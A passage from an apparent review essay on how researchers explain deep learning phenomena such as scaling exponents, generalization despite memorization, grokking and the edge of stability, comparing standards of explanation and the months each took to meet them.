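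Language itself may supply the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues derive one for the amount of data in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (2026), from two properties of text. The correlation between tokens that are n places apart falls like n^(−β), and the benefit still to be had from reading more than n previous tokens falls like n^(−γ). In a text of D tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about D^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a length of about D^(1/(2β)), and the remaining loss falls like

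D^(−γ/(2β))

If β were 1 and γ were 0.3, the exponent would be 0.15. Cagnetta and colleagues report that the formula matches the scaling of language models trained from scratch on two collections of text. One can count the correlations without training anything, but measuring how much a long context helps requires a good predictor of text, which in practice means a trained model, so the forecast is not fully independent of neural networks.

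| Source of the exponent | Exponent | What one must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | 2/d for data, or more for smooth targets | The dimension and the smoothness |
| Separate skills | α for size, α/(1 + α) for data | How often each skill is needed |
| Strong superposition | 1 for width | That superposition is strong |
| Statistics of language | γ/(2β) for data | How correlations and the benefit of context decline |

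Only the superposition and language accounts in the table predict an exponent from quantities people can currently measure. They can both be right, because one concerns the width of the model and the other the amount of data. A good test would be to publish the predicted exponent for a new kind of text, such as computer code or a language with very different grammar, before training models of different sizes on it.

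### Grading a prediction

A reader can grade a successful prediction by its risk, its precision and its distance from the original setting. Risk is how unlikely the result would have been if the explanation were false. Precision is how narrow a range of outcomes the explanation allowed. Distance is how much the task, the network and the training method differ from those in the original setting.

| Prediction | Risk | Precision | Distance |
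|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy collapses below a critical dataset size | High, since several rivals give no reason for a threshold | Low, because the theory doesn't give the size | Short: the same task and nine similar ones |
| Weight decay doesn't change the collapse | High | High, since the expected change is zero | Short |
| Some networks semi-grok | Low, because the theory allowed either outcome | Low | Very short: one task |
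| The central flow gives the size of the oscillations | High, since ordinary gradient flow has none | High | Moderate: six kinds of network, all small |
| A fitted scaling law gives the loss of a larger model | Moderate, since other smooth curves may agree | High | Mostly a change of size |
| Loss falls in proportion to 1/width | High | High | Long: from toy models to language models |

A prediction made public before the experiment deserves a higher grade for risk, because readers can see that nobody adjusted it to fit the result. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend this practice, called preregistration, for research on deep learning phenomena. Preregistration matters less when the argument leaves nothing to adjust. For example, the claim that weight decay shouldn't affect ungrokking follows from a cancellation that anyone can check, even if the claim was made after the experiment.

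A successful prediction supports only the assumptions it depended on. We can find these by removing one assumption at a time and checking whether the prediction still follows. If we drop the assumption that the generalizing circuit is slower to learn, a network should still ungrok on a small dataset, because ungrokking depends only on which circuit needs a smaller parameter norm to produce the same logits. The ungrokking experiments therefore don't support the slower-learning assumption, which the theory needs to explain why generalization is delayed.

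## Which standard researchers apply when they call a puzzle solved

Researchers who announce an explanation rarely state what standard an explanation must meet. We have to infer their standard from the evidence they treat as enough, the faults they find in rival explanations, and the kinds of paper that conferences accept. The question of why large neural networks generalize at all is a good case to study, because several groups have announced an answer and other researchers have denied that it answers the question.

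### Networks that can memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one, which a network can only memorize, and trained the same designs again with the same settings. Without weight decay or altered copies of the images, they got these accuracies:

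| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them. The test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

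These results undermine the usual theoretical reason for expecting a model to generalize, which is that it can represent only a limited range of functions. One measure of that range, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of the best available function at matching random labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a task with two classes, the theory guarantees that

test error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + a small term

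If a network can match any labels, its complexity is 1, and the only guarantee is that its test error will not exceed 100%. Explicit regularization doesn't explain why the network generalizes either. Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with weight decay and randomly cropped training images, and only about three points lower without them.

Only the labels differ between the two runs, so a quantity that depends just on the network's size, design or training method can't account for the difference between 86% and 10% accuracy on new images. Part of that difference needs no theory, since nobody could predict random labels on new images. It is harder to explain why training on the true labels finds parameters that also work on new images, when many other settings fit those labels perfectly, including settings that merely memorize them.

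### An early claim of success

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that, in linear models, gradient descent finds an exact fit with small weights. They did not think this explained why some network designs generalize better than others. Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, tried to extend the result to deep networks. Their argument has three steps:

1. When a linear model separates two classes and trains on the usual classification loss, gradient descent moves towards the solution with the widest margin, the gap between the classes, wherever it starts.
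2. A wide margin gives a low test error if the data have little noise, which roughly means that a clear gap really does separate the classes.
3. Close to a perfect fit, the loss of a deep network has the shape of a valley that curves in some directions and is flat in others. A linear model with more parameters than examples has a valley of the same kind, so gradient descent should behave similarly in both.

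They tested the third step by repeatedly adding noise to the weights of a trained five-layer network and retraining it. The training loss returned to its old level each time, but the weights grew larger and the test loss kept rising. The valley picture predicts this, because training corrects the noise in the curved directions and leaves it in the flat ones.

Poggio and colleagues wrote that their approach "seems to explain away the generalization puzzle", and described its rigour as that of a physicist rather than a mathematician. *Theory IIIb* (2018), a follow-up a few months later, claimed that the results for linear networks extend to deep ones "and thus resolve the puzzle".

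Poggio and colleagues considered it enough to derive the effect in a solvable setting and argue that real networks resemble that setting. The resemblance is the weak part of the explanation. The valley picture describes a network that is already close to a perfect fit, so we cannot use it to predict which of the many perfect fits training will reach. A network that has memorized random labels sits in the same kind of valley. The condition about noise separates the two cases, but we still need to know what gives photographs a clear gap between classes and how the network finds it.

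Diaz-Rodriguez describes later experiments by Lyu and Li (2020), who tracked the margin in image networks that had already fitted their training data and found that it kept growing. This supports the account's claim that training widens margins in deep networks, but it doesn't show that wide margins are the reason these networks generalize.

But four years later, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) wrote in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* that there still did not appear to be a satisfactory explanation of the puzzle.

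### Whether older theory already had the answer

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that there was never a reason to rethink generalization. In his view people were relying on the wrong part of the existing theory. Rademacher complexity penalizes a model for everything it could represent. A different kind of guarantee, several decades old, depends on the particular function that training selects. For a function h trained on n examples, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

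test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

P(h) is the weight given to function h before seeing the data, and the weights of all possible functions add up to at most 1. The guarantee holds for any such weights, but a poor choice makes it loose. Wilson gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. If a trained network compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

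If a network trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 compresses to 8,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.24, so the test error is at most 24 points above the training error. A network that has memorized random labels can't be compressed nearly as far, because 50,000 random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and any file that reproduces them all will almost certainly be at least about that long. The square root for that network comes to 1.07, which guarantees nothing. The formula therefore distinguishes between two networks with the same design and the same training accuracy.

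The 8,000 bits in this example are one bit for about every 200 of Inception's parameters. That is severe compression, but real results are in this range. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who bound the CIFAR-10 test error of a model with millions of parameters at 16.6%. If compressing a network changes its answers, the guarantee applies to the changed network.

Wilson also offers a toy model, a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on the coefficient of xʲ proportional to γʲ, where γ is greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalized more heavily. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise. Wilson remarks that if neural networks force us to rethink generalization, so does this polynomial. He uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference like this one, which favors some solutions without ruling any out.

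Wilson's argument refutes the claim that networks defy all existing theory. Whether it explains their success depends on what one wants explained. The guarantee uses the training error and the size of the compressed file, which have to be measured after training. It explains why a network that fits the data and compresses well should do well on new images, but not why training produced such a network.

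Wilson suggests that as networks grow, the settings that fit the data and generalize come to fill much more of the parameter space than those that overfit, so almost any search would find them. His most striking evidence is an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who picked parameters at random until they found a setting with low training loss, and got networks that generalized about as well as ones trained in the ordinary way. If Wilson is right, Poggio and colleagues were wrong to make gradient descent central. But random guessing is too slow for large training sets, so it is hard to know whether the same holds at the scale where the puzzle matters most. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions.

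Simon and colleagues cite Wilson for the idea that deep learning has an implicit bias towards simple functions. They think the idea captures something important, but that researchers still need to specify how the bias arises in neural networks, which will require a close study of training. One of their open problems is whether networks minimize any precise notion of complexity, such as description length, circuit size or the size of the weights.

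Wilson and Simon's group largely agree about the facts, but they could accept all of each other's mathematics and still disagree about whether the behaviour has been explained. Wilson wants to show that the behaviour follows from known principles, which is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation as deduction. Simon and colleagues want to know what in the training process selects a good function.

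### A written list of requirements

Unusually, Chatterjee and Zielinski wrote their standard down. They took one requirement from the random-label experiment, borrowed the next three from Nagarajan and Kolter, and added three of their own. A theory of generalization should:

- explain with one account why the same set-up generalizes on some data and memorizes other data
- explain why wider or deeper networks generalize better
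- apply to the network that training actually produces, with no modifications, added noise or infinite limits
- predict that the gap between training and test performance shrinks as the training set grows
- explain in the same way why networks generalize when training stops early and when it runs to the end
- work without relying on random batches, since training on all the data at once also generalizes
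- be as general as the phenomenon, without depending on one activation function, loss or type of task

Their own theory is about how training examples interact. Each example pulls the parameters in a direction, and gradient descent follows the average pull. Pulls that many examples share add up in the average, while a pull from only one example contributes little. A network that changes mostly in shared directions doesn't depend much on any single example, so it should do well on new ones.

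They illustrate this with a linear model that has six inputs and four training examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has one private input, and all of them share the sixth. Every nonzero input equals the answer, which is 1 or −1. The average gradient is four times as large for the shared input's weight as for the weight on each private input used in training. Starting from zero, gradient descent therefore ends with weights of 0.8 on the shared input and 0.2 on each of those private inputs, which fits all four examples. For a fifth example with a new private input, the model predicts 0.8 times the right answer. In the "random" dataset, the sixth input is always zero, so gradient descent puts a weight of 1 on each private input used in training, and the model predicts 0 for the fifth example.

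Replacing the average pull with the median tests the proposed cause by intervening on it. Each private input matters to only one of the four examples, so its median pull is zero and only the shared weight moves. That weight reaches 1, and the model predicts the fifth example exactly. The median version also learns nothing on the random dataset. This small case counts against explaining generalization by the size of the weights, because the solution with larger weights generalizes better. Its squared weights sum to 1, compared with 0.8 after ordinary gradient descent.

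Chatterjee and Zielinski object similarly to explanations based on small weights in deep networks. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes the sum of the squared weights but not the network's outputs. They also call such explanations incomplete without an account of why gradient descent leads to small weights, and why it doesn't find the large weights of a memorizing solution on real data too.

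Guarantees based on compression do well on the written list. They separate real from random labels, and they improve with more data as long as the compressed file grows more slowly than the training set. Chatterjee and Zielinski objected in 2022 that such bounds typically covered only randomized versions of a network. Wilson answers that the bounds also apply to ordinary trained networks, and that recent ones become tighter for larger models. Chatterjee and Zielinski would probably still call them incomplete, because they rely on a property of the trained network without explaining how it came about. The requirement to explain this isn't a separate item on the list, but it rules out more of the rival accounts than any item there.

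They believe that their own theory meets all seven requirements, while admitting that the one about width and depth needs more work. Since they chose three of the seven themselves, this is less impressive than it sounds. They also acknowledge that when they measure agreement between the pulls over a whole network, it can be high on random data, because the later layers agree even while the earlier ones memorize. And if random guessing generalizes as well as gradient descent, agreement between gradients can't be necessary for generalization. What each account leaves unexplained is easier to see side by side:

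| Account | Why the network generalizes | What still needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Poggio and colleagues | Near a perfect fit, gradient descent behaves as in a linear model and widens the margin | How training reaches that fit among all the others |
| Wilson | The network fits the data and compresses well | Why training produces a compressible network |
| Chatterjee and Zielinski | Training moves mostly in directions that help many examples | Why real images produce such directions in a given network |

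### Testing the proposed measures on many networks

Many theories of generalization come with a complexity measure. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) defines this as any measurement of a network, such as the size of its weights, that should be lower when the gap between training and test performance is smaller. Researchers can therefore apply the standard of prediction by computing the measure for many networks and checking whether it ranks them correctly by the size of that gap.

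Most papers that proposed a generalization measure had tested it on only a few models. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and compared more than 40 measures. They found that some measures failed in surprising ways and others looked promising.

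The result depends on how researchers combine the comparisons. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that the methods of Jiang and colleagues can hide both failures and successes. For example, a measure might order 95% of pairs correctly when two networks differ in depth, but only 35% when they differ in width. With equal numbers of each, it gets 65% right overall, which is better than chance, even though it does worse than chance on width. Dziugaite and colleagues want a measure to work across a whole range of settings, as an explanation should if it claims to cover them all.

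*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) proposed a public contest on the same problem. One group of networks was trained on CIFAR-10 with two possible values each for the number of filters, number of layers, dropout, weight decay and batch size, allowing 32 combinations. According to the proposal, theoretical bounds are often far too large to be meaningful as bounds, but they are still informative if they rank networks correctly. It also notes that many measures work on only one dataset or respond to only one kind of change.

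A bound could meet Wilson's standard and still lose the competition, because valid bounds on networks' errors don't necessarily rank the networks correctly. Suppose one network's error is guaranteed to be at most 17% and is actually 12%, while another's is guaranteed to be at most 20% and is actually 8%. Both guarantees are true, but they put the networks in the wrong order.

A competitor could also do well without explaining anything. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (Mežnar and Škrlj, 2020) describes an entry that came eighth. Mežnar and Škrlj created simple metrics and searched automatically for the combination that worked best on the networks provided. This is a sensible way to enter a contest, but the combination has the same weakness as a curve fitted to grokking times. The tests are most useful for finding evidence against a theory. If a theory implies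 that a measure controls generalization, and the measure ranks networks incorrectly when only their width changes, that result counts against the theory.

### What conferences reward

Publication figures give some idea of how much attention these puzzles attract, but not of the standard that reviewers apply. Of the 389 papers that Jeffares and van der Schaar found at 2024 conferences, 149 were at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. They counted even a passing mention of "double descent", "grokking" or "lottery ticket", so the number of papers that try to explain one of the three must be smaller. By June 2025, the papers that introduced the three phenomena had 7,272 citations in total.

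Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite a study by Birhane and colleagues (2022) of the values stated in machine learning papers. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and generalization in 89%, and over half mentioned real-world applications. These figures cover machine learning as a whole, and they suggest that a paper is easier to justify if it improves a result than if it only adds understanding.

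Diaz-Rodriguez argues that the field rewards work that raises the score on a shared benchmark, often without showing which change was responsible, and work that proves a theorem in an idealized setting, often without saying what should be observable in a real network if the idea is right. Diaz-Rodriguez asks reviewers to stop rejecting papers mainly because they lack a record score or a fully general theorem, and to check instead whether data could contradict the central idea. The argument rests on examples rather than a count of reviews, but it fits the history of the generalization puzzle. Poggio and colleagues could announce a solution based on a derivation without having to say which rival results would have proved them wrong.

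Jeffares and van der Schaar make the related criticism that papers on these phenomena do little to compare competing explanations. They acknowledge that their view of the typical paper is subjective. If they are right, this would help explain how several accounts of the same puzzle can each be published as a success.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that authors often fail to separate explanation from speculation. One of their examples is batch normalization, a widely used method that rescales a network's activations during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly a change in the distribution of those activations, but never defined it precisely enough to test. Later authors repeated the explanation as if it were established, apparently because the method worked.

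### Standards that researchers have proposed

Simon and colleagues list seven qualities that they want from a theory of deep learning. It should be:

- fundamental, starting from the training process itself
- mathematical, with exact statements about quantities
- predictive, with claims that simple experiments can check
- comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one picture
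- intuitive, so that it makes deep learning less mysterious
- useful to people who build networks
- humble, or explicit about what it doesn't cover

They would allow interim assumptions about a network's weights or performance, as long as someone eventually derives those assumptions from the training process. The compression argument relies on such an assumption. Wilson's guarantee is mathematical, fairly intuitive, and computable for a real network, but it isn't yet fundamental, because we still measure compressibility instead of deriving it.

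The list describes a whole theory and would be too demanding for a single phenomenon. An account of grokking can be right without covering the representations in image networks. Simon and colleagues also don't say how to trade one quality against another. For example, a comprehensive theory may be hard to grasp, and they don't want a theory to include every detail, which they compare to a map at full scale.

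Jeffares and van der Schaar call grokking, double descent and lottery tickets edge cases because these phenomena seldom cause trouble for people who build practical systems, and they doubt that solving one for its own sake achieves much. They distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which researchers fit to one phenomenon after the fact, from broad explanatory theories about deep learning in general, which a surprising phenomenon can help correct. Their joke about prime numbers is an extreme case of the narrow kind. Double descent contributed to the broad kind by making researchers reconsider whether larger models must eventually overfit.

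Jeffares and van der Schaar judge research by its practical consequences, including indirect ones. Work on grokking, for example, led Prieto and colleagues (2025) to notice a numerical instability in softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and to develop a more stable version. They also quote Jonathan Frankle, who co-discovered lottery tickets, as saying that he no longer thinks people should work on them as a research area, though he thinks people can learn much from the original paper about how to do science.

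Jeffares and van der Schaar answer three objections. The first is that some research is driven purely by curiosity. They reply that this is unusual in deep learning, where most people hope for some eventual use. This is probably true, but it only describes what most researchers want, and someone who is simply curious about grokking can ignore it. The second is that researchers already look for broader lessons. They agree that some do, but think that typical papers show little sign of it. The third is that nobody can know in advance which theories will turn out to be useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies and individual researchers make such estimates all the time. That seems right for choosing between projects, though useful results can still come as a surprise, as when work on delayed generalization in a division table led to a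 better softmax.

### Is usefulness part of explanation?

Jeffares and van der Schaar write that two explanations can be equally accurate but "unequal in their utility". If so, usefulness doesn't make an explanation correct. It helps us decide which explanations to look for and how much time and money to spend on them.

An explanation can also succeed without being useful. Nanda and colleagues explained very well how a transformer adds numbers modulo 113, although nobody needs a transformer for that. Thousands of people found batch normalization useful, but the explanation that accompanied it was doubtful. Judging these explanations by usefulness would give the wrong answer in both cases.

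An explanation's breadth bears on whether it is correct, because an account that applies to many networks makes more predictions and has more chances to fail. Usefulness is easy to confuse with breadth, but it doesn't bear on correctness. The count of prime numbers would remain a bad explanation even if it turned out to be an easy way to decide when to stop training.

Practical success can still be evidence for an explanation if researchers used the explanation to decide what to change. Chatterjee and Zielinski weaken the directions that help only a few examples, and the network then memorizes less. This result supports their explanation because the method acts on the cause they proposed. A better optimizer found by trial and error might be just as useful, but it would not be evidence for or against their explanation.

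## How the choice of standard changes the measured pace of explanation

How quickly researchers explain surprising results about neural networks depends on which paper we accept as the explanation. The lag is the time from the first report of a phenomenon to the work that meets a chosen standard. It can be years longer if we require evidence from ordinary trained networks than if we accept the first toy theory that shows the effect.

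### Five phenomena and two standards

The lenient standard used here requires only a toy theory or a derivation in which the effect appears. The strict standard requires an account of how training produces the effect, and that account must pass a test in normally trained networks, through either an intervention or a new prediction.

The dates are months of first submission to arXiv, the public archive where researchers usually post papers before peer review. Lags are in months.

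| Phenomenon | First report | Lenient standard met | Lag | Strict standard met | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent | Dec 2018 | Mar 2019 | 3 | Mar 2020 | 15 |
| Grokking | Jan 2022 | May 2022 | 4 | Sep 2023 | 20 |
| Edge of stability | Feb 2021 | Sep 2022 | 19 | Oct 2024 | 44 |
| Neural collapse | Aug 2020 | Nov 2020 | 3 | Oct 2024 | 50 |
| Scaling laws | Jan 2020 | Apr 2020 | 3 | Open in Oct 2026 | At least 81 |
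| Median | | | 3 | | 44 |

The strict median is almost fifteen times the lenient one, which illustrates how much the standard matters. Five famous phenomena are not a representative sample, so neither median estimates how long explanation usually takes.

The strict dates are for the removal of the double descent peak with weight decay, the confirmation of ungrokking, the central flow, and a proof that covers the training of networks that collapse. Grokking also has an intermediate date, twelve months after Power and colleagues reported it, when Nanda and colleagues submitted their account of the addition network. That date would count if identifying a mechanism were enough, but the mechanism explains much better how the network adds than why it generalized late.

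Other strict dates are open to argument, and with only five cases, changing one date can more than halve the median. In May 2021, nine months after the first report of neural collapse, Zhu and colleagues confirmed that networks also collapse on random labels. The table uses 2024 because the account they were testing leaves out training. Even the 2024 proof needs two linear layers at the end of the network, so accepting it is rather generous. Using 2021 would cut the strict median from 44 months to 20. Dating the explanation of the edge of stability to September 2022 would have the same effect. That date can be defended, since Simon and colleagues credit the work on self-stabilization, as well as the central flow, with predictions that closely match experiments.

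A reader impressed by the exponents that theorists predicted in 2025 and 2026 might count scaling laws as explained at that point. Simon and colleagues think that no framework can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings. They add that the measured exponents don't look like the simple fractions that an elementary argument about dimension might give, and that they may depend on the architecture and the optimizer. The median would be 44 months whether or not scaling laws were counted as explained.

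### Where the clock starts and stops

Leaving out phenomena that nobody has explained makes the pace look faster. If scaling laws were left out, the median time to explanation under the strict standard would be 32 months. An unexplained phenomenon should be included, with its present age as the minimum time to explanation.

Recent phenomena that are still unexplained can distort the median lag. If a sixth phenomenon had appeared in October 2024 and was still open, recording its lag as exactly 24 months would treat it as explained today and lower the median to 34 months. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient as a survivor only for the time the trial followed them. That method would keep the median here at 44 months.

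Choosing phenomena because researchers have explained them also makes the pace look faster. In November 2016, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues asked why networks that can memorize random labels generalize on real ones. The table omits this puzzle, and researchers still dispute the answer 119 months later. Adding it as an open case raises the strict median to 47 months. Other puzzles never became famous. For example, Simon and colleagues describe a regularity in which the first-layer weights of trained networks come to emphasize the input directions that most affect the output. It has only partial explanations so far.

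A fairer sample would start from a list that somebody drew up before knowing which puzzles researchers would solve. Simon and colleagues published such a list in 2026, with ten open directions that they expect a theory to resolve within a decade. It includes predicting scaling exponents and explaining why optimizers like Adam train large language models better than simpler methods. Some items, such as what a theory of natural data would look like, are too broad to say when they have been resolved, so someone would have to write down now what would count as an answer.

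Measuring the lag from when a phenomenon was named usually makes it shorter, because people have often seen the effect before then. Cohen and colleagues cite signs of the edge of stability from 2018 onwards. Simon and colleagues cite a study of scaling laws from 2017, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* dates the discovery of grokking to 2021. Double descent was seen as early as 1989, and the first theory of it came in 1990. If we measure from these sightings and use the 1990 theory for double descent, the median lag under the lenient standard rises from three months to about a year.

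Earlier theory can make the lag between a report and its explanation almost meaningless. As Loog and colleagues point out, the 1990 proof already showed the minimum-norm fit improving away from the peak, and the 1989 paper had shown that regularization helps. Hastie and colleagues submitted their derivation less than three months after Belkin and colleagues reported the curve, but much of the groundwork was decades old. Measuring the lag from 1989 to 2019 would be no better, because theorists had begun to solve the problem within a year.

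The measured lag also depends on whether we use archive or journal dates. Belkin and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2019 and Hastie and colleagues published theirs in 2022, so journal dates would turn a lag of three months into one of about three years. Archive dates can make the lag too short, because Hastie and colleagues revised their paper four times by December 2020, and using the first date means dating anything they added later too early.

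Counting explanations that later fail also makes the pace look faster. Batch normalization is an extreme case, with a lag of zero, because its inventors published their vague explanation together with the method. In the table, the toy theory of grokking by Liu and colleagues may be one of these failed explanations, because it got the effect of weight decay on a transformer backwards. By September 2023, researchers had offered at least five kinds of explanation for grokking, including one that attributes it to sudden spikes in the loss. "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues for the explanation that Nanda and colleagues had sketched in an appendix in January 2023. If that explanation is right, the lenient lag for grokking should be 12 months instead of 4.

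The first account of neural collapse has also become less convincing, because collapse is not the best solution when the model has several nonlinear layers. If we also replaced that account's date with October 2024, the lenient median would be 12 months.

### The unexplained half of the edge of stability

A wrong date is easier to notice than an entry that treats only the easier part of a puzzle as the phenomenon. The edge of stability, for example, has a strict date in the table because its entry covers why sharpness stops rising near 2/η but not why it rises.

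*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), the original report, treated the rise in sharpness as part of the same behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers lowered the learning rate partway through training, which raised the threshold. Lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.005, for example, moves the threshold from 200 to 400. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped only at the new threshold. So something keeps pushing the sharpness up throughout this regime, and self-stabilization only holds it back. If a full explanation has to include what drives the sharpness up, the edge of stability has been open for 68 months and the strict median becomes 50. Leaving out both open cases would then lower the median to 20.

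Under the lenient standard, even the rise counts as explained. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists a proof from 2022 for two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear step, and later results for other simplified models. A network with just two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Let it learn to make their product equal 1, with the loss

L = ½(ab − 1)²

If both weights start at 0.1, gradient descent keeps them equal. When both equal s, the sharpness is the larger of 1 − s² and 3s² − 1:

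| Both weights | Sharpness |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.43 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 |

The sharpness falls, then climbs as the weights approach the solution. When the weights are larger, a small change in one of them changes the product more. This is a how-possibly explanation, and it is unclear how much of the rise in sharpness in a vision transformer comes from the same cause.

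"SGD at the Edge of Stability" also gives a general condition. A small step of gradient descent changes the sharpness S by about ηα, where

α = −⟨∇L, ∇S⟩

The sharpness therefore rises whenever the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness. This is correct but mostly restates the question, since it doesn't explain why the two directions agree so often in real networks. The paper links their agreement to changes in the features a network learns.

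*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (October 2026) proves that the sharpness of a tiny nonlinear classifier rises at every training step until it passes 2/η. The cause is the shape of the classification loss. When the network assigns probability p to the right answer, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and less than 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. The classifier starts with very confident outputs, and the curvature grows as training moves p towards 0.5.

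The theorem's conditions are narrow. The learning rate η must be at least 0.9, and three starting values must add up to within 1/8 of −6ηN, where N is the step by which the sharpness has passed the threshold. For a learning rate of 1 and ten steps, the sum must be within 1/8 of −60. This cause also can't account for every case in ordinary networks. Cohen and colleagues show the sharpness of a vision transformer trained on squared error rising to 2/η, even though the curvature of squared error doesn't depend on the network's output.

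*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness* (2026) solves a model of deep linear networks exactly and finds that imbalanced label noise drives sharpening. Experiments on realistic datasets support this. But the paper describes the effect as a new form of progressive sharpening, different in nature from earlier ones, and says that its framework does not explain the edge of stability. Citing it as the answer to the 2021 puzzle would therefore change which phenomenon is being explained.

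Better descriptions may help more than another solvable case. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness starts to rise only after it passes through a minimum, and that the rise accompanies a rapid drop in the loss. The rise doesn't occur when the learning rate is so high that the sharpness settles below its starting value. The two-weight network reproduces the minimum. A theory of real networks should reproduce all these facts and ideally predict how far the sharpness would rise if nothing limited it.

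### When a strict standard understates progress

Under a strict standard, an explanation does not count as progress until it is complete, although people may have used parts of it for years. The transfer of learning rates between models of different widths is a good example.

The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, and searching for it on a very large model is expensive. Suppose the last layer adds up the activations h₁ to h_m of m neurons, using weights a₁ to a_m. One step of gradient descent changes each weight aᵢ by −ηghᵢ, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The output then changes by

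−ηg(h₁² + … + h_m²)

If the activations are about 1 in size, the sum is about m, the network's width. With a learning rate of 0.001, the change (ignoring the sign) is therefore 0.1g at a width of 100 neurons and 10g at 10,000. Setting η = η₀/m for this layer makes the change the same at every width.

The Tensor Programs theory extends this reasoning to a whole network by writing learning rates as η₀ × width^c and finding suitable exponents c. Simon and colleagues explain that, as width goes to infinity, every choice of exponents that avoids divergence and trivial results leads to one of two kinds of training, one where the features stay frozen and one where they keep changing. Since most tasks need features that change, this determines how the learning rate should depend on width.

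Engineers can then search for η₀ on a small model and use it in a large one. Simon and colleagues compared transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text, and found that the best learning rate fell as width grew under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under the theory's scaling.

By the strict standard, learning-rate transfer is still unexplained, because the theory doesn't fully explain why it works so well. The theory concerns infinite width, whereas the width of a real model is far smaller than the size of its dataset. The best η₀ might have settled only at widths that nobody uses, which would have made the method useless. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that a few statistics of the network settle quickly and roughly determine the best setting, but they describe this work as steps towards closing the gap between theory and practice.

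Similarly, theorists can derive how the learning rate should change with batch size, the number of examples used at each step. When the batch grows fourfold, plain gradient descent needs about four times the learning rate, while Adam needs about twice. These rules help people set up training runs even though nobody can calculate how a run will end.

A partial account is safest to rely on when its mistakes are easy to detect. An engineer who doubts a transferred learning rate can try a few others on a medium-sized model. The strict standard makes more sense if an error would stay hidden until a system was in wide use.

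### Whether the science can mature in time to help with AI safety

Simon and colleagues give safety as one reason to want a theory of deep learning. They argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate, and that a theory could identify the quantities and mechanisms that matter for oversight. An optimist could cite the lenient median to argue that theorists explain new phenomena within a few months, while a pessimist could use the strict one to argue that they need years.

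The lenient median is poor support for optimism. It mostly shows that theorists can quickly find some simple system with the same behaviour, and a safety engineer learns little from that about the system at hand. The strict median is more relevant but may still be too hopeful, because the tests behind it used small networks or small tasks, and none of them explains a behaviour of a frontier language model. Simon and colleagues expect that building up to large language models will take considerable time, and they note that major sciences have usually needed several decades to develop.

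The lag also affects how many puzzles are open at once. If one important puzzle appears each year and each takes 44 months to explain, about four are open at any time. If each took three months, usually none would be open. Under the strict standard, researchers could therefore make steady progress and still always have several unexplained phenomena in the systems people use.

A long lag matters most when the explanation applies only to the model that prompted it. If someone noticed a worrying behaviour in October 2026 and took 44 months to explain it, they would finish in June 2030, when people would probably be using different models. The explanation would still help if it had been shown to apply to new architectures and larger models. An explanation that predicts new cases is therefore more useful here than a complete account of an old network.

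Still, the strict median alone doesn't show that the science will arrive too late. Safety work doesn't need an explanation of everything, and groups can study different puzzles at the same time. To block a particular behaviour in a particular model, an engineer may need a well-tested mechanism but no theory of how training produced the behaviour. A claim that training will never produce it needs much more. Anyone who doubts that the science will arrive in time should say which explanation is missing and what decision depends on it.

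### Research done by AI systems

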